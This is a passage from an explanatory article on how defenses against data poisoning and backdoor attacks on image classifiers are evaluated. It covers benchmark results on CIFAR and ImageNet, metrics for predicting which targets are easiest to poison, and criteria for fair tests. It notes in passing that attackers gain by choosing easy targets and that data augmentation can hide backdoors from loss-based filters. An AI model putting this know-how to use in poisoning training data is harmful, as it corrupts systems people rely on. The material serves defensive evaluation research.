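Someone who chose a defense based on CIFAR-100 results would have rejected the only one that worked on ImageNet. With NAD, their ImageNet model would have been no better than random guessing.

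Attack success rates reveal little about such broken models. A network that gives every ImageNet picture the same label has an accuracy of 0.1%. If that label is the attacker's, the measured attack success is 100%, and otherwise it is zero. This probably explains the 50% attack success for NAD, since the figure was also 50% when the data contained no poison.

Some attacks barely worked even without a defense. Narcissus, an optimized clean-label trigger, had a success rate of at most 1.7% on ImageNet. Abad and colleagues left such cases out of the averages.

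Testing every defense with its default settings treated them equally, but developers had mostly chosen those settings on small datasets. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defenses. Part of the collapse on ImageNet may therefore come from settings that a competent defender would adjust. Chance also affected the results. In ten repetitions of one CIFAR-100 experiment, clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

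### What happened to the loss-based training defenses

Anti-Backdoor Learning was the clearest example of a loss-based defense in these experiments. It isolates the images with the lowest loss and makes the model unlearn them. CBD also relies on backdoors being learned quickly. It trains one network just long enough to capture the backdoor, then trains a second to rely on different features. The table shows the average clean accuracy for both defenses.

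| Defense and dataset | No poison | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, CIFAR-100 | 79.9% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 53.1% | 17.9% |
| CBD, CIFAR-100 | 44.1% | 48.0% | 59.9% | 46.4% | 40.6% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, ImageNet | 69.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CBD, ImageNet | 31.2% | 32.3% | 32.7% | 30.5% | 30.0% |

Without poison, Anti-Backdoor Learning left accuracy at the undefended level, but on ImageNet accuracy collapsed completely with as little as 0.5% poison. The difference is odd because the method isolates and unlearns 1% of the images whether or not any of them contain a trigger. The unlearning step may not have run normally on the unpoisoned data, in which case the first column is little help in judging how much accuracy the method sacrifices. CBD reduced accuracy severely even without poison. The attack success rate against it on CIFAR-100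 varied between 13% and 46% with no clear trend.

A larger benchmark, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also found that how well Anti-Backdoor Learning works depends on the poison rate. It ran 11,492 evaluations with 12 attacks, 16 defenses and poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. Against the clean-label backdoor on CIFAR-10, the defense isolated 500 images for the model to unlearn. At a 10% poison rate, all 500 were poisons. At 5%, none were, so the model unlearned 500 clean images and kept the backdoor.

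The perfect result at 10% is less impressive than it looks because, at that rate, every image in the target class has the trigger. A clean-label attacker poisons only images of the target class, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which is 10% of the total. Isolating any 500 images from the target class therefore gives a perfect score.

DBD, another loss-based defense in the benchmark, first trains the network without labels and then uses the loss to find suspicious examples while training the final classifier. In most cases, attacks on DBD succeeded more often when there was more poison. Several other methods did worst at intermediate rates. For methods that fine-tune on clean data, Wu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on data with 5% poison fits the clean data so well (99% accuracy, compared with 92% at 10% poison) that fine-tuning hardly changes it. A defense that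 passes a test at 10% may therefore fail against an attacker who uses less poison.

Wu and colleagues also tested the assumption behind these defenses directly. In most cases the loss fell faster on poisons than on clean images, especially with more poison or a stronger trigger. With BadNets patches, however, the loss on poisons sometimes stayed at least as high as on clean images, although the backdoor worked well at test time. They suspect that random crops cut the small patch out of some training images, which then look mislabeled. If so, ordinary data augmentation can hide a backdoor from a low-loss filter with no effort by the attacker, and it may also have contributed to the conflicting early results on which images a network learns first.

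### Average success hides the hard and easy targets

Even with a fixed network, dataset and poison rate, results depend on which images the attacker targets. Xu and colleagues propose a way to predict how hard a target will be without running an attack. They train M networks on clean data for N epochs each and count how often the networks classify the target x_t correctly:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{M\times N}$$

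On CIFAR-10, the study measured ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) using 100 networks and 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. It then took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each class, and ran 72,000 gradient matching attacks on them.

For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the high-EPA images and 94% on the low-EPA ones. For cars, it succeeded 22% of the time on one that the networks almost always recognized (EPA 0.999) and 90% on one with an EPA of 0.68. The final model's confidence doesn't reveal this difference. In one comparison, two groups of airplanes both had a final confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the high-EPA group and 91% on the lower-EPA group.

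The attack's success depended on how hard the target was, as well as on the amount of poison. It succeeded 70% of the time on the easiest targets with 50 poisoned images (0.1% of CIFAR-10), and 72.5% of the time on the hardest targets with 2,500, which is 50 times as many.

The attacker's chosen label matters too. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure how large a single training step on the target, with the wrong label y_p, would have to be to change the prediction:

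$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f(x_t;\,w_c-\eta\, g)=y_p\}$$

where f gives the model's prediction, w_c are the clean model's parameters and g is the gradient of the loss on the target with that label. For ships, the average distance was 0.085 for the label that was easiest to induce and 0.119 for the hardest, with attack success rates of 93% and 67%. For horses, the distances pointed the wrong way. Computing all nine distances for an image takes about a second, whereas training one poisoned network from scratch can take over an hour and a half.

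These measures separate extremes better than they rank ordinary images. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, which explains about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, it was −0.51. On Tiny ImageNet, EPA did not predict attack success, and in one test the targets it rated easiest were the hardest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images per class, which makes predictions during training erratic.

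Some of the apparent vulnerability may not come from poisoning. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and label, the clean model already predicted the label the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations when they tested δ. Most of them presumably involve low-EPA images, so if the comparison by EPA still includes them, they raise the success rate for those images.

Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report attack success on the hardest targets, which they call the worst case. That is the worst case for the attacker, but a defense does worst on the easiest targets, and an attacker who is free to choose will choose those. Xu and colleagues do advise defenders to give the easiest targets extra protection, for example by having a person check the images.

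### What a fair test would contain

A test of a defense should start with attacks that work well in the same setup without the defense. It should report both the number of poisons and their share of the data, and cover several poison rates, because both attacks and defenses can get worse as the rate rises. Abad and colleagues consider two datasets of very different difficulty and two unrelated types of network more informative than six similar ones. They also want every defense in a comparison to receive the same amount of tuning.

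The number of trials determines what a test can detect. With N independent trials and a success rate p, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a 45% success rate, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 trials and 11 with 20. Trials of targeted attacks should deliberately include easy targets, because 20 random targets have a 36% chance of missing a weakness that affects 5% of images.

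Clean accuracy, running time and the effect on unpoisoned data should appear beside attack success, not merged with it. BackdoorBench includes a combined score that shows the danger. With ΔASR as the drop in attack success and ΔACC as the drop in clean accuracy, the score is

$$\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ACC}})+1}{2}$$

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces attack success from 100% to zero but also reduces accuracy from 94% to 10% scores 0.58, so it ranks higher even though it ruins the model. Wu and colleagues also measure how often the defended model gives triggered images their correct label, which exposes such failures. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, many defenses stopped the model from giving triggered images the attacker's label but did not restore the correct one.

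Few teams have the resources for all of this, so Abad and colleagues propose a public list of reusable baseline results. Such a list can't supply an adaptive attack, because someone has to design one for each new defense. Cinà and colleagues suggest automatic checks that would at least flag tests in which the attack never adapted to the defense. The large benchmarks would fail such a check, because Schwarzschild and colleagues attacked only undefended models and the other two teams ran the same standard attacks against every defense.
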